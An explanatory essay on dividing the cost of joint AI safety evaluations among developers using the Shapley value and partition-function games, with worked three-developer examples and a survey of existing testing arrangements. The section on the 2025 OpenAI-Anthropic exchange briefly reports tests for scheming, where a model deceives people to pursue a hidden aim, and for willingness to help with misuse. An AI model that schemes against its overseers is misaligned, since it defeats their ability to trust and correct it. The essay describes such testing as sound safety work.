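# Sharing the cost of joint AI safety testing: does the Shapley value with externalities apply?

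## Sharing the cost of joint safety tests, and the ordinary Shapley value

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or will do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, break into a computer network unaided, or mislead the people who supervise it. AI developers can each test their own models, or they can form a consortium, a group that runs safety evaluations together and divides the cost. An equal split is not obviously fair, because the members need different tests and each newcomer changes what the others gain. A newcomer brings money, another model to compare results with, and perhaps staff who can run a test that nobody else in the group can run.

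The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing a joint gain or cost by contribution. It gives each participant the average of what that participant adds to the groups it could join. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and economists have since used it to share the costs of runways and irrigation ditches and to measure voting power in parliaments. Whether it suits a consortium of AI developers depends on several assumptions, at least one of which is doubtful for safety testing.

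Pooling saves money mainly because much of an evaluation's cost is fixed. Someone has to write the tasks, decide what counts as a dangerous result, build an isolated environment for the model to act in, and check that the scoring works, and this work costs about the same whether one model is tested or five. Pooling also keeps developers from bidding against each other for the few experts who can judge whether a model's answer about virology would really help an attacker. Finally, a shared suite makes results comparable. If two developers each use their own tests, they cannot tell whether a gap in scores comes from the models or the tests.

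Firms in other industries face much the same choice. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) models companies in a network, such as a food supply chain, where contamination at one supplier spreads to its customers. Each firm can pay to protect itself, or the firms can pay together to remove the sources of risk. Joint security can be cheaper, since one firm's precautions also protect its partners. But firms differ in their security costs and in the penalties they face if something goes wrong, and a dispute over the shares can block a plan that would have left all of them better off. A rule for dividing the cost is a way to settle that dispute in advance.

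### Players, coalitions and worth

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematics that treats groups as the actors and does not model the moves they make when bargaining. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines the basic terms. A game has a finite set $N$ of $n$ players, here the developers. A coalition is any group of players that acts together, from a single player to all of them, and the coalition of all players is called the grand coalition. Three developers A, B and C can form seven coalitions: each alone, the three pairs, and the whole group.

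The worth $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the total net benefit, in money, that the coalition obtains. The characteristic function $v$ is a table that gives each coalition one worth, with zero for the empty coalition. Leaving out the empty coalition, the table has seven entries for three developers and 1,023 for ten. It does not record how a coalition obtained its worth, such as which member ran which test, in what order, or with whose staff.

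A single number can describe a coalition only if its members can split their gains in any proportion, a condition called transferable utility. Serrano describes it as money that transfers payoff from one player to another at a rate of one to one. In a consortium, each developer must be able to put a dollar figure on what it gains, even when the gain is easier dealings with a regulator or an avoided accident. A developer that gains a lot must also be able to pay one that gains little. Theorists have extended the Shapley value to games without transferable utility, but they have not agreed on a single extension, and Serrano lists three main ones.

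The last piece of vocabulary is the marginal contribution, which is what a coalition loses when one member leaves it. For player $i$ in coalition $S$ it is

$$v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\}),$$

where $S\setminus\{i\}$ means the coalition without $i$. An obvious way to reward contribution would be to pay every developer its marginal contribution to the grand coalition. As Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, points out, the payments would then generally fail to add up to the amount available.

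### The formula

Shapley's construction gets round this difficulty. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the worth of the group inside. In any single order these amounts add up exactly to $v(N)$, because each step starts where the previous one ended. A single order is arbitrary, though, and may favour whoever happens to arrive at a good moment. So the rule averages over all $n!$ orders:

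$$Sh_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N,\; i\in S}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which the other members of $S$ arrive before $i$ and everyone else arrives after. With three players, the weight is one third for a player's worth on its own, one sixth for its marginal contribution to each of the two pairs that include it, and one third for its marginal contribution to the whole group.

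A participant's contribution in this sense can differ greatly from its size. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which any coalition with at least 51 votes has a worth of 1 and any other has a worth of 0. Two parties hold 48 seats each and four hold one seat each. The Shapley value gives 0.3 to each large party and 0.1 to each small one, ten times the small party's share of the seats, because the two large parties need the small ones to beat each other. If the seats are instead split 46, 46, 5, 1, 1 and 1, the party with five seats receives one third, the same as each party with 46, and the one-seat parties receive nothing, since no majority depends on them. A small laboratory whose biologists are indispensable to a test could be in the position of the five-seat party, and would then have a large Shapley value however little computing power it owned.

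### Four axioms, and Young's three

Shapley derived the formula by starting with conditions that a fair division should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all. In the conditions below, $\varphi_i(v)$ is the payoff that a rule gives to player $i$ in the game $v$.

- Efficiency: $\sum_{i\in N}\varphi_i(v)=v(N)$. The rule hands out the whole worth of the grand coalition, with nothing left over and no deficit.
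- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\varphi_i(v)=\varphi_j(v)$. Two developers that add the same to every group receive the same.
- Additivity: $\varphi(v+w)=\varphi(v)+\varphi(w)$, where $v+w$ is the game in which every coalition's worth is the sum of its worths in the two games. A consortium that keeps one account for biological tests and another for cybersecurity tests can divide them separately or merge them first, and the payoffs come out the same.
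- Null player: if $v(S)=v(S\setminus\{i\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains $i$, then $\varphi_i(v)=0$. A developer that never adds anything receives nothing.

The efficiency and symmetry axioms require a little less than their names suggest. Serrano remarks that the efficiency axiom amounts to economic efficiency only when separate groups never lose by merging. If three developers spend more on coordinating than they save on tests, a rule can divide the full worth of the grand coalition and still leave them worse off than if they had tested separately. Symmetry takes into account only the figures in the table. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) gives an irrigation example in which two ranchers may need the same length of ditch, and so have identical cost figures, although one waters far more land. Two developers that need the same tests may differ just as much in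 revenue.

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. This can be shown by starting with a simple game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it includes every member of a fixed group $T$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ add nothing, so the null player axiom gives them zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal payoffs, and by efficiency each receives $1/|T|$. The same reasoning covers any multiple of such a game. Every characteristic function is a sum of multiples of these simple games, in exactly one way, so additivity fixes the payoffs in every other game.

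The proof depends heavily on additivity, the axiom least clearly about fairness. Serrano calls it simply a mathematical property that makes the solution easier to compute. A developer disputing its invoice might reasonably ask why such a property should determine what it owes. It is also odd that the formula is built entirely from marginal contributions when none of the axioms mentions them, except possibly the one about null players.

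In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young gave a better answer. He dropped additivity and the null player axiom and put a single condition in their place, marginality, which Hart states as follows: if

$$v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})=w(S)-w(S\setminus\{i\})$$

for every coalition $S$, then $\varphi_i(v)=\varphi_i(w)$. In words, a player's payoff depends on its own marginal contributions and on nothing else. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality.

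The two discarded axioms follow from efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Hart derives the null player axiom in a couple of lines. A player that never adds anything has the same marginal contributions as in a game where every coalition is worth zero. Efficiency and symmetry give every player zero in that game, so by marginality this player also receives zero in the original game. Additivity takes longer to derive, and Hart calls it surprising that it follows at all.

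*Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2007) gives the argument by breaking the game into the simple games described above, each with its own group $T$, and using induction on the number of simple games. If a player is missing from one of the groups, that group's simple game adds nothing to the player's marginal contributions, so deleting it leaves the player's payoff unchanged. The payoff in the smaller game is already known by induction. The remaining players belong to every group. They are interchangeable, so they split what remains equally.

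Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, uses monotonicity, a slightly stronger condition than the one Hart states: if a player's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its payoff must not fall. This is attractive for a consortium that lasts several years, because a developer that improves its testing tools, and so adds at least as much as before to every possible group, can be sure that the improvement will not lower its payoff.

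Players can also arrive at the Shapley value by bargaining, without an arbitrator. Serrano describes a procedure devised by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. A randomly chosen player proposes a division of $v(N)$, which takes effect if all the others accept. If anyone refuses, there is a fixed chance that the proposer leaves with nothing and the others bargain over what they can obtain without it. Otherwise the same group starts again. Refusing an offer therefore risks losing the proposer's marginal contribution. When the players' strategies ignore the history of past offers, there is only one stable outcome, and on average it pays each player its Shapley value. The procedure assumes that every player knows what each smaller group could achieve.

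### Three developers and nested test suites

The simplest case involves only costs. Suppose developer A has a modest chat model and needs a basic suite of tests that costs 3 million dollars. Developer B's model also writes and runs code, so B needs the basic suite plus cybersecurity tests, for 6 million dollars in all. Developer C has the most capable model and needs all of these tests plus long trials under expert supervision, for 12 million dollars in all. Suppose also that running another model through an existing suite costs nothing. (In practice it uses some computing time, which the consortium can charge to each developer directly.) The cost $c(S)$ of serving a coalition $S$ is then the cost of the largest suite that any member needs, which is 3 million dollars for A alone, 6 million for B alone or for A and B together, and 12 million for any group that includes C.

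Economists know this structure as an airport problem, after its first application. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves every smaller one, and the airlines have to share its cost. Thomson's survey describes a rule that people often propose spontaneously on first meeting the problem, and that users of irrigation ditches have long followed in practice. Cut the facility into segments and let everyone who uses a segment pay equally for it. With the costs in rising order $c_1\le c_2\le\dots\le c_n$, player $i$ pays

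$$x_i=\frac{c_1}{n}+\frac{c_2-c_1}{n-1}+\dots+\frac{c_i-c_{i-1}}{n-i+1}.$$

All three developers use the first 3 million dollars' worth of tests, so each pays 1 million. B and C use the next 3 million and pay 1.5 million each. Only C uses the last 6 million, so it pays for all of it. In total, A pays 1 million, B pays 2.5 million and C pays 8.5 million, which adds up to 12 million.

Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that this rule of thumb produces exactly the Shapley value. Working through the six orders in which the developers can join confirms this. In each order, a developer pays for the tests it needs that earlier arrivals have not bought. Figures are in millions of dollars.

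| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

In B's column, B pays 3 when only A has come before it, 6 in each of the two orders where it comes first, and nothing when C has already arrived. The total is 15, so B's payment averages 2.5 over the six orders. The two methods would agree with other numbers too. Only B and C need the cybersecurity tests, and whichever of them arrives first pays for the whole set. Each arrives before the other in half of the orders, so on average each pays half. The same argument works for every segment, however many developers there are.

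The example also confirms Hart's warning about marginal contributions to the grand coalition. If either A or B left, the other two developers would still need the full suite, so the group would save nothing. If C left, the group would save 6 million dollars. Charging each developer only the cost it adds to the full group would therefore raise 6 million of the 12 million dollars needed.

The Shapley shares cover the whole bill, and no group pays more than it would for a suite of its own. A and B together pay 3.5 million dollars instead of 6 million, and B and C pay 11 million instead of 12 million. Thomson imposes this limit on every rule in the survey, since a group that paid more than its own costs would be subsidising the others. Testing separately, the three developers would spend 21 million dollars in total, so joint testing saves 9 million. A saves 2 million, and B and C save 3.5 million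 each.

Benefits have played no part so far, and additivity explains why the consortium can leave them out. Suppose developer $i$ gains $b_i$ from having its own model tested, whoever else takes part. The worth of a coalition is then

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}b_i-c(S),$$

which is the sum of a game about benefits and a game about costs. In the first, a developer adds exactly $b_i$ to every coalition and so receives $b_i$. In the second, it bears its cost share $x_i$. Its payoff is $b_i-x_i$, and nobody has to know $b_i$ to write the invoice.

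This convenience is easily lost, even in a case this simple. Suppose testing is worth only 2 million dollars to A. A would not buy a suite for 3 million on its own, so its worth alone would be 0 instead of a loss of 1 million. Changing that one entry in the table lowers A's share to about 0.67 million dollars and raises the other two to about 2.67 million and 8.67 million. The consortium would therefore need to know what testing is worth to A after all, and A would have a reason to understate it.

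### The assumption about outsiders

Every figure above relies on a table that gives each coalition a single worth, so the worth of A and B together is the same whether C runs the full suite, half of it or no tests. Serrano mentions in passing the assumption behind the characteristic function, that players outside a coalition cannot prevent it from obtaining its payoffs. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, regard this assumption as an important shortcoming, because what a group obtains often depends on how the others have organised themselves. Their examples include international treaties, where the members' gains depend on whether the countries that stay out form their own bloc, and joint research ventures between firms.

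The assumption is nearly true for the price of a test suite, since C's actions barely change what A and B pay to build a set of cybersecurity tests. It can fail for the benefits of testing. If B and C test together and catch a dangerous flaw that all current models share, A may learn of it without having paid anything. If B and C agree on a standard that customers come to expect, A may lose business by not following it. In both cases A's worth alone depends on whether B and C are working together, and a table with a single entry for A cannot record the difference. Game theorists handle such cases with a larger table, the partition function, which has a separate entry for every way the outsiders may group themselves.

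This problem also affects the marginal contribution, on which both Shapley's formula and Young's theorem depend. When B leaves a coalition with A, the formula requires a single number for what A loses, but A may lose one amount if B then tests alone and a different amount if B joins C.

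## When outsiders are affected: games with externalities

A developer that joins a consortium may change what its fellow members gain and what developers outside it gain. People loosely call both effects "externalities". The ordinary Shapley value handles any effect on fellow members, however large. It is inadequate only when a coalition's worth depends on how the players outside it group themselves.

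Suppose A has been testing alone and B joins it, bringing engineers who have spent years building cybersecurity tests. A's own testing improves as soon as they arrive. The characteristic function counts this improvement, although A may regard it as a windfall from B's work. The function assigns one worth to A alone and another to A and B together, and the difference is B's marginal contribution, which includes the effect of B's arrival on both companies' results. Harmful effects are included too. If B's lawyers insist on approving every report before A can read it, the delay lowers the worth of the pair and therefore B's marginal contribution.

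By testing together, B and C may catch a flaw common to all current models that they would have missed testing apart. If A learns of it for free, the worth of A's coalition changes, even though A is its only member whether B and C work together or apart.

To tell the two apart, keep the coalition as it is, regroup everybody else, and see whether its worth changes. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) puts this formally: a game has externalities if some coalition $S$ belongs to two partitions $P_1$ and $P_2$ of the players, and

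$$v(S,P_1)\neq v(S,P_2).$$

If no coalition meets this condition, one number per coalition is enough and the ordinary Shapley value applies.

Some benefits that economists would normally call externalities fail this test. Suppose C publishes all its results whether it works alone or with B, and B has nothing to add to them. A then gains the same amount from C's publications whether or not B and C work together, so a single entry for A is enough, as long as it includes that gain.

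### The partition function

Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, introduced the partition function. A coalition structure, or partition, places each player in exactly one coalition. Three developers have five coalition structures: all separate, all together, or one of the three pairs with the remaining developer alone. An embedded coalition is a coalition taken together with the partition it belongs to, written $(S,P)$, and the partition function gives each embedded coalition a worth $v(S,P)$. A's two worths in the example of the shared flaw are

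$$v(\{A\},\{\{A\},\{B\},\{C\}\})\quad\text{and}\quad v(\{A\},\{\{A\},\{B,C\}\}).$$

A characteristic function is the special case in which such numbers are always equal.

With three developers, the table grows only from seven entries to ten. A pair still has one worth, because the single outsider has nobody to merge with, but a developer on its own can have two, depending on whether the other two work together. With four developers, a pair can also have two worths for the same reason, and a developer on its own can have five. With ten developers, the table grows from 1,023 entries to 562,595.

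Externalities are positive if mergers among outsiders help a coalition and negative if they hurt it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, call externalities positive only if every merger of two outside coalitions raises the coalition's worth, and negative only if every such merger lowers it. De Clippel and Serrano also allow the worth to stay the same. If A gains when B and C merge, but B and C are unaffected by mergers that exclude them, the externalities are positive only under this weaker definition. Many games fit neither label. For example, a merger of B and C might help A by producing useful fixes, while a merger of A and C takes customers away from B.

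The standard economic example is a market in which a few firms choose how much to produce. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, work it out for four identical firms that may form cartels. If there are $m$ cartels, counting a firm on its own as a cartel of one, each cartel earns

$$\frac{K}{(m+1)^2},$$

where $K$ depends on demand and production costs. Four separate firms earn $K/25$ each. If two of them merge, three cartels remain and each earns $K/16$, so the profit of each outside firm rises by 56 percent. The merged firms now share $K/16$, which is less than the $2K/25$ they earned apart. They cut production to keep the price up, and the outsiders sell more at the higher price. The outsiders thus gain from a merger that leaves the merging firms worse off.

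*Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, a paper on groups of cooperating software agents, traces negative externalities to shared resources and conflicting goals, and positive ones to partly overlapping goals. Safety testing has all three. Developers compete for customers, but none of them wants an accident that prompts regulators to crack down on the whole industry. They also draw on the same few outside experts, though the sign of the resulting externality is hard to predict. If B and C merge and book every available virologist for a year, A suffers, but if they share one team instead of each hiring its own, the merger frees experts for A.

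### Groupings and actions

A partition function records how outsiders have grouped themselves, but not what they do. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, stress that all its externalities pass through the coalition structure. This restriction can seem strange when applied to climate treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol, which Chander (2015) cites in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* because signatories depend on the actions of countries that did not sign. A signatory presumably cares how much those countries emit, and cares about their grouping only so far as it affects their emissions.

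The restriction does no harm if each grouping leads to definite actions. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, describes worth as a summary of an underlying game in which players choose actions. For each coalition structure, we treat each coalition as a single player that maximises its members' total payoff. We then find an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no coalition would gain by changing only its own, and enter the resulting payoffs in the table. These payoffs depend on the coalitions' actions, even though the table doesn't list them.

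Ray and Vohra apply this method to public goods, which resemble published safety tests. Suppose three identical developers can pay for such tests, and that total spending of $G$ million dollars is worth $2\sqrt{G}$ million to each of them, whoever pays. A coalition of $s$ developers counts the benefit to all its members, so if it were the only one paying it would choose $G$ to maximise

$$2s\sqrt{G}-G,$$

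which gives $G=s^2$. A pair therefore spends 4 million dollars. The third developer, which would have been content with total spending of 1 million, adds nothing and still gains 4 million. The pair also ends up with 4 million, after its costs, but has to divide it between two. If all three merge, they spend 9 million and have 9 million left over.

The method fails when all three developers stay separate. Together they spend 1 million dollars, but any division of that bill is an equilibrium. One developer might pay everything and gain a net 1 million while the others gain 2 million each, or all three might pay equally. Chan requires each coalition structure to have a single solution, or several that give the same payoffs, because otherwise the worths are indeterminate. An extra assumption, such as equal payment by identical developers, would determine the worths here.

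A testing consortium faces a more practical version of the same problem. If B and C test together, they might publish their findings, keep them private, or use them to sell a safety certificate that A cannot offer. A's worth would differ in each case, although the coalition structure is the same. The partition function fits if the grouping determines what B and C do with their findings, for instance because every testing agreement in the industry requires publication. If B and C are free to choose, the entry for A is a guess about their behaviour or an average over several possibilities.

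*Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) defines externalities directly in terms of outsiders' actions. Externalities are positive if those actions can only widen a coalition's options, and negative if they can only narrow them. A coalition's worth then depends on what we assume the outsiders will do. An old approach is to assume the worst and credit each coalition only with what it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. This gives one number per coalition, so the ordinary Shapley value applies again.

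The drawback is that the externalities vanish by construction, as Chan points out, and the assumption is often implausible. Ray and Vohra find it hard to see why a cartel should fear that its rivals will flood the market until nobody makes a profit. For the same reason, A need not assume that B and C would withhold a discovery they had strong reasons to publish.

### The three-developer example

A small example shows how the treatment of outsiders changes the division. Joint testing costs 12 million dollars, as with the nested test suites, but the other figures are new. Each developer gains 12 million before costs if all three test together, so the grand coalition is worth 36 minus 12, or 24 million dollars. A and B as a pair are worth 12 million, A and C 13 million, and B and C 14 million. A developer alone is worth nothing, because testing would cost it as much as it gained.

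Without externalities, this is an ordinary game, and the Shapley value assigns $7.5 million to A, $8 million to B and $8.5 million to C. Three variations change only what a lone developer gets when the other two work together.

| Coalition | The other developers | No externality | Case 1: spillover to A | Case 2: spillover to all | Case 3: exclusion harms A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | none | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
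| A and B | C alone | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A and C | B alone | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| B and C | A alone | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A | B and C separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B and C together | 0 | 9 | 9 | −3 |
| B | A and C separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A and C together | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C | A and B separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | A and B together | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

In case 1, only B and C together have the skills to find flaws that matter to the whole industry, and they publish what they find. Without running a test, A then gains $9 million, three quarters of the $12 million it would gain before costs as a member. Neither pair that includes A finds anything useful to an outsider.

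In case 2, every pair publishes findings worth 9 million to the developer outside it. Each of the three developers can therefore free ride, that is, gain from the others' testing without paying for it.

In case 3, B and C are the two developers whose approval customers value most. When they test together, customers begin to ask for their joint certificate, and A loses 3 million dollars. This is best understood as a net figure, since A might also learn something useful from the pair's published work. For example, A could gain 2 million from better safeguards and lose 5 million in sales.

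The worths in cases 1 and 2 come from de Clippel and Serrano, who use them to study free riding on an unspecified public good. They note that case 2's figures feature prominently in a 2003 paper by the economist Eric Maskin, and they obtain case 1 by letting only one player free ride. Case 3 reverses the sign of the externality on A and has no counterpart in their paper.

The grand coalition has the highest total in every case, but only narrowly in the first two. If B and C test together and A takes the spillover, the total is 14 plus 9, or 23 million dollars, against 24 million for all three. With a spillover above 10 million, the developers' total would be higher with A outside. In case 3 the corresponding total is only 11 million, so leaving A out is costly for the group, even though the pair loses nothing.

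The ordinary Shapley formula requires a single figure for A alone. That figure has a weight of one third in A's payoff, so entering 9 million dollars instead of 0 raises A's payoff by 3 million and lowers the combined payoff of B and C by the same amount.

### The argument for an extended value

Economists have extended the Shapley value to partition functions in several ways, each of which gives the ordinary value when there are no externalities. The case for using one of these extensions in a safety-testing consortium rests on five premises:

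1. A coalition's worth depends on how the developers outside it group themselves.
2. Developers can express their benefits in money and can pay one another.
3. They can know the worths in the table, at least roughly.
4. Every developer joins, and the grand coalition has a higher total worth than any other coalition structure.
5. It is fair to pay developers according to what they contribute.

If the way outsiders group themselves makes no difference, the ordinary Shapley value gives the same answer, so there is no need to build the larger table. The remaining premises are the same as for the ordinary value, but externalities make some of them harder to satisfy.

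Lucas and Maceli (1977), in *Discrete Partition Function Games*, list the assumption of side payments among the shortcomings of the classical theory, though they think critics sometimes overstate such objections. They study a version of the partition function game in which each way of dividing the players into coalitions gives every player a fixed payoff. If developers could not compensate each other, this version would describe them better, and a rule for sharing the total would have no purpose.

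To calculate the worths, someone needs the price of a test suite and an estimate of what A would gain or lose if B and C tested without it. Nobody observes that situation in a consortium that includes all three.

The extended values divide the worth of the grand coalition, so they assume that every player joins. Macho-Stadler and colleagues say this may be the most suitable assumption when the grand coalition maximises the joint surplus. Chander calls such a game "grand-coalition superadditive", meaning that the worth of the grand coalition is at least the sum of the coalitions' worths in any other partition.

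With externalities, a series of mergers can lower the total value of all the coalitions even when each merger benefits the parties to it, as the economist Isa Hafalir showed in 2007. Suppose three developers are worth 4 million dollars each when they test separately. If two merge, the pair is worth 9 million and the third falls to zero, because customers move to the pair. If the third then joins, the whole group is worth 10 million. Both mergers benefit the parties to them, since 9 is more than 4 plus 4, and 10 is more than 9 plus 0. But the group's 10 million is less than the 12 million the three developers were worth separately.

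The fairness premise is a moral judgment, and the same table is just as compatible with an equal split or a division by revenue. The premise is also incomplete, because developers who agree to pay by contribution must still decide which of the possible losses from a member's departure measures that member's contribution.

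## How AI developers test together now, who pays and who else is affected

The case for an extended value assumes that a coalition's worth depends on how the developers outside it group themselves. AI companies already cooperate on safety testing in several ways, so there is some evidence to check this against, but none of their arrangements quite matches the three-developer example, in which everyone contributes to a single bill.

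### An exchange of tests between two companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on models the other had already released, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI's account of the method doesn't mention a joint budget or a payment between the companies. The exchange seems to have worked like barter, with each side supplying tests and staff and receiving the other's findings. Barter needs no cost formula as long as both sides contribute about equally. A developer with few tests of its own would have little to trade.

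Anyone could read the results. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a hidden aim, and found the lowest rates in o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Letting a model reason before answering did not always help, and Claude Opus 4 did worse with it. A third developer could use these results for free and learn not to rely on extra reasoning to prevent deception.

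Only part of that benefit is an externality in the partition function sense. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public interface, so it could have run and published many of the tests without Anthropic's help. The agreement added results from tests with some safeguards relaxed. These results are less useful to outsiders for comparing models than results from a shared test suite would be. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

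### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which large AI companies cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They support an AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research on the risks of advanced models. In March 2025, the Forum announced a voluntary agreement to share safety information.

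The Forum announced the fund in October 2023 with more than 10 million dollars from its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. Donors cover part of the research cost, so the companies have only the rest to divide. Felstead found very few public details of how the information sharing works, and Felstead's summary of the Forum does not cover what each member pays.

Any developer can use research that the fund's grantees publish, but only members of the agreement receive its warnings. If B and C begin to warn each other about flaws, A does not suffer a negative externality merely by missing their warnings, because it knows as much as it did when they worked apart. A loses only if the warnings improve B's and C's products enough to take customers from it, or if B and C would otherwise have published what they now share privately.

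MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, comes closer to offering a shared test suite. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chat models by how often they give unsafe answers in twelve categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Engineers from member organisations do much of the work in joint working groups, so part of what members contribute is unbilled staff time. MLCommons publishes practice questions but keeps the questions behind the official grades secret, to stop developers from training their models on them. Outsiders can therefore practise for free but must go to MLCommons for an official grade.

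### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced models. Taxpayers fund both, so developers do not have to split the main bill, although they still spend staff time and have to give the testers access. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions a joint testing exercise that the two bodies ran when each was still called an AI Safety Institute.

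In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary testing framework. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The blogger Alex Goryachev (2026) wrote in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that by early August the White House was reviewing the framework with those three companies and Meta. The framework allows a company to submit a model for government tests up to 30 days before public release, with a promise of confidentiality. As long as the results stay confidential, outsiders learn nothing from them directly, but they still benefit if the government catches a dangerous ability that would have caused an accident.

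Government testing also changes what a developer can obtain by itself. If a public institute ran some of the same tests for free, A's worth alone in the three-developer example would rise above zero. This would raise A's payoff under the ordinary Shapley value, but it is not an externality, because the increase would not depend on whether B and C worked together.

### Auditors under the White House accord

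On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

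In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. None of the five dated commitments that Stan lists sets a fee, creates a common fund or requires two companies to use the same auditor.

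Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue it jointly. The accord is coordination by that definition, because each company hires its own auditor. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, describes the labs as paying their own inspectors, so there is no joint bill to divide.

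A joint cost could still arise inside an auditing firm. Suppose an auditor spends 6 million dollars on a set of cybersecurity tests and uses it for three clients. That cost has to be divided among the clients, just as the cost of a runway has to be divided among the airlines that share it, but here the auditor decides the split by setting its prices. It might charge each client 2 million dollars, or charge the first client the full price and the others only for the extra work.

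Anthropic had already begun before the companies agreed on dates. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. METR will publish its risk assessments, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Other developers may therefore see the conclusions without the technical details they would need to fix the same flaw.

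### How outsiders gain

Outsiders benefit most directly from published tests, and the 2025 exercise is the clearest example. The benefit is modest, because Meta would still have to run the tests to find out whether its own models have the weaknesses reported in Claude and GPT models. A would get a spillover as large as the 9 million dollars in case 1 of the three-developer example only if B and C found flaws that nearly all models share and published enough detail for A to fix them without much testing of its own.

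A second benefit is that better testing may prevent accidents that harm the whole industry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that unsafe products can lead to burdensome regulation, lawsuits and lost reputation. Such regulation rarely applies only to the company that caused the problem. Under the White House accord, all six companies promised controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, whether or not their own models had done so.

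How much joint testing reduces the risk of accidents depends on how much better it is at finding dangerous abilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a simple way to think about this. They place danger on a single scale and assume that a test can only find an ability that the model really has. The highest level that the tests detect is thus a lower limit on the true level. Suppose a model has reached level $y_t$, beyond a threshold $y^*$ at which its developer had promised to act. If the tests are equally sensitive over the whole range between the two, with sensitivity $r$, the chance that they fail to reveal the crossing is

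$$e^{-r(y_t-y^*)}.$$

Doubling a test's sensitivity squares the chance of missing the crossing, so a 50 percent chance becomes 25 percent and a 10 percent chance becomes 1 percent. If B and C could double the sensitivity of their tests by pooling experts, A would face a much smaller risk of being affected by the reaction to an accident at either company. But Bova and colleagues do not model pooling, and they acknowledge that test sensitivity is hard to estimate. Finding a danger also prevents an accident only if the developer acts on the result.

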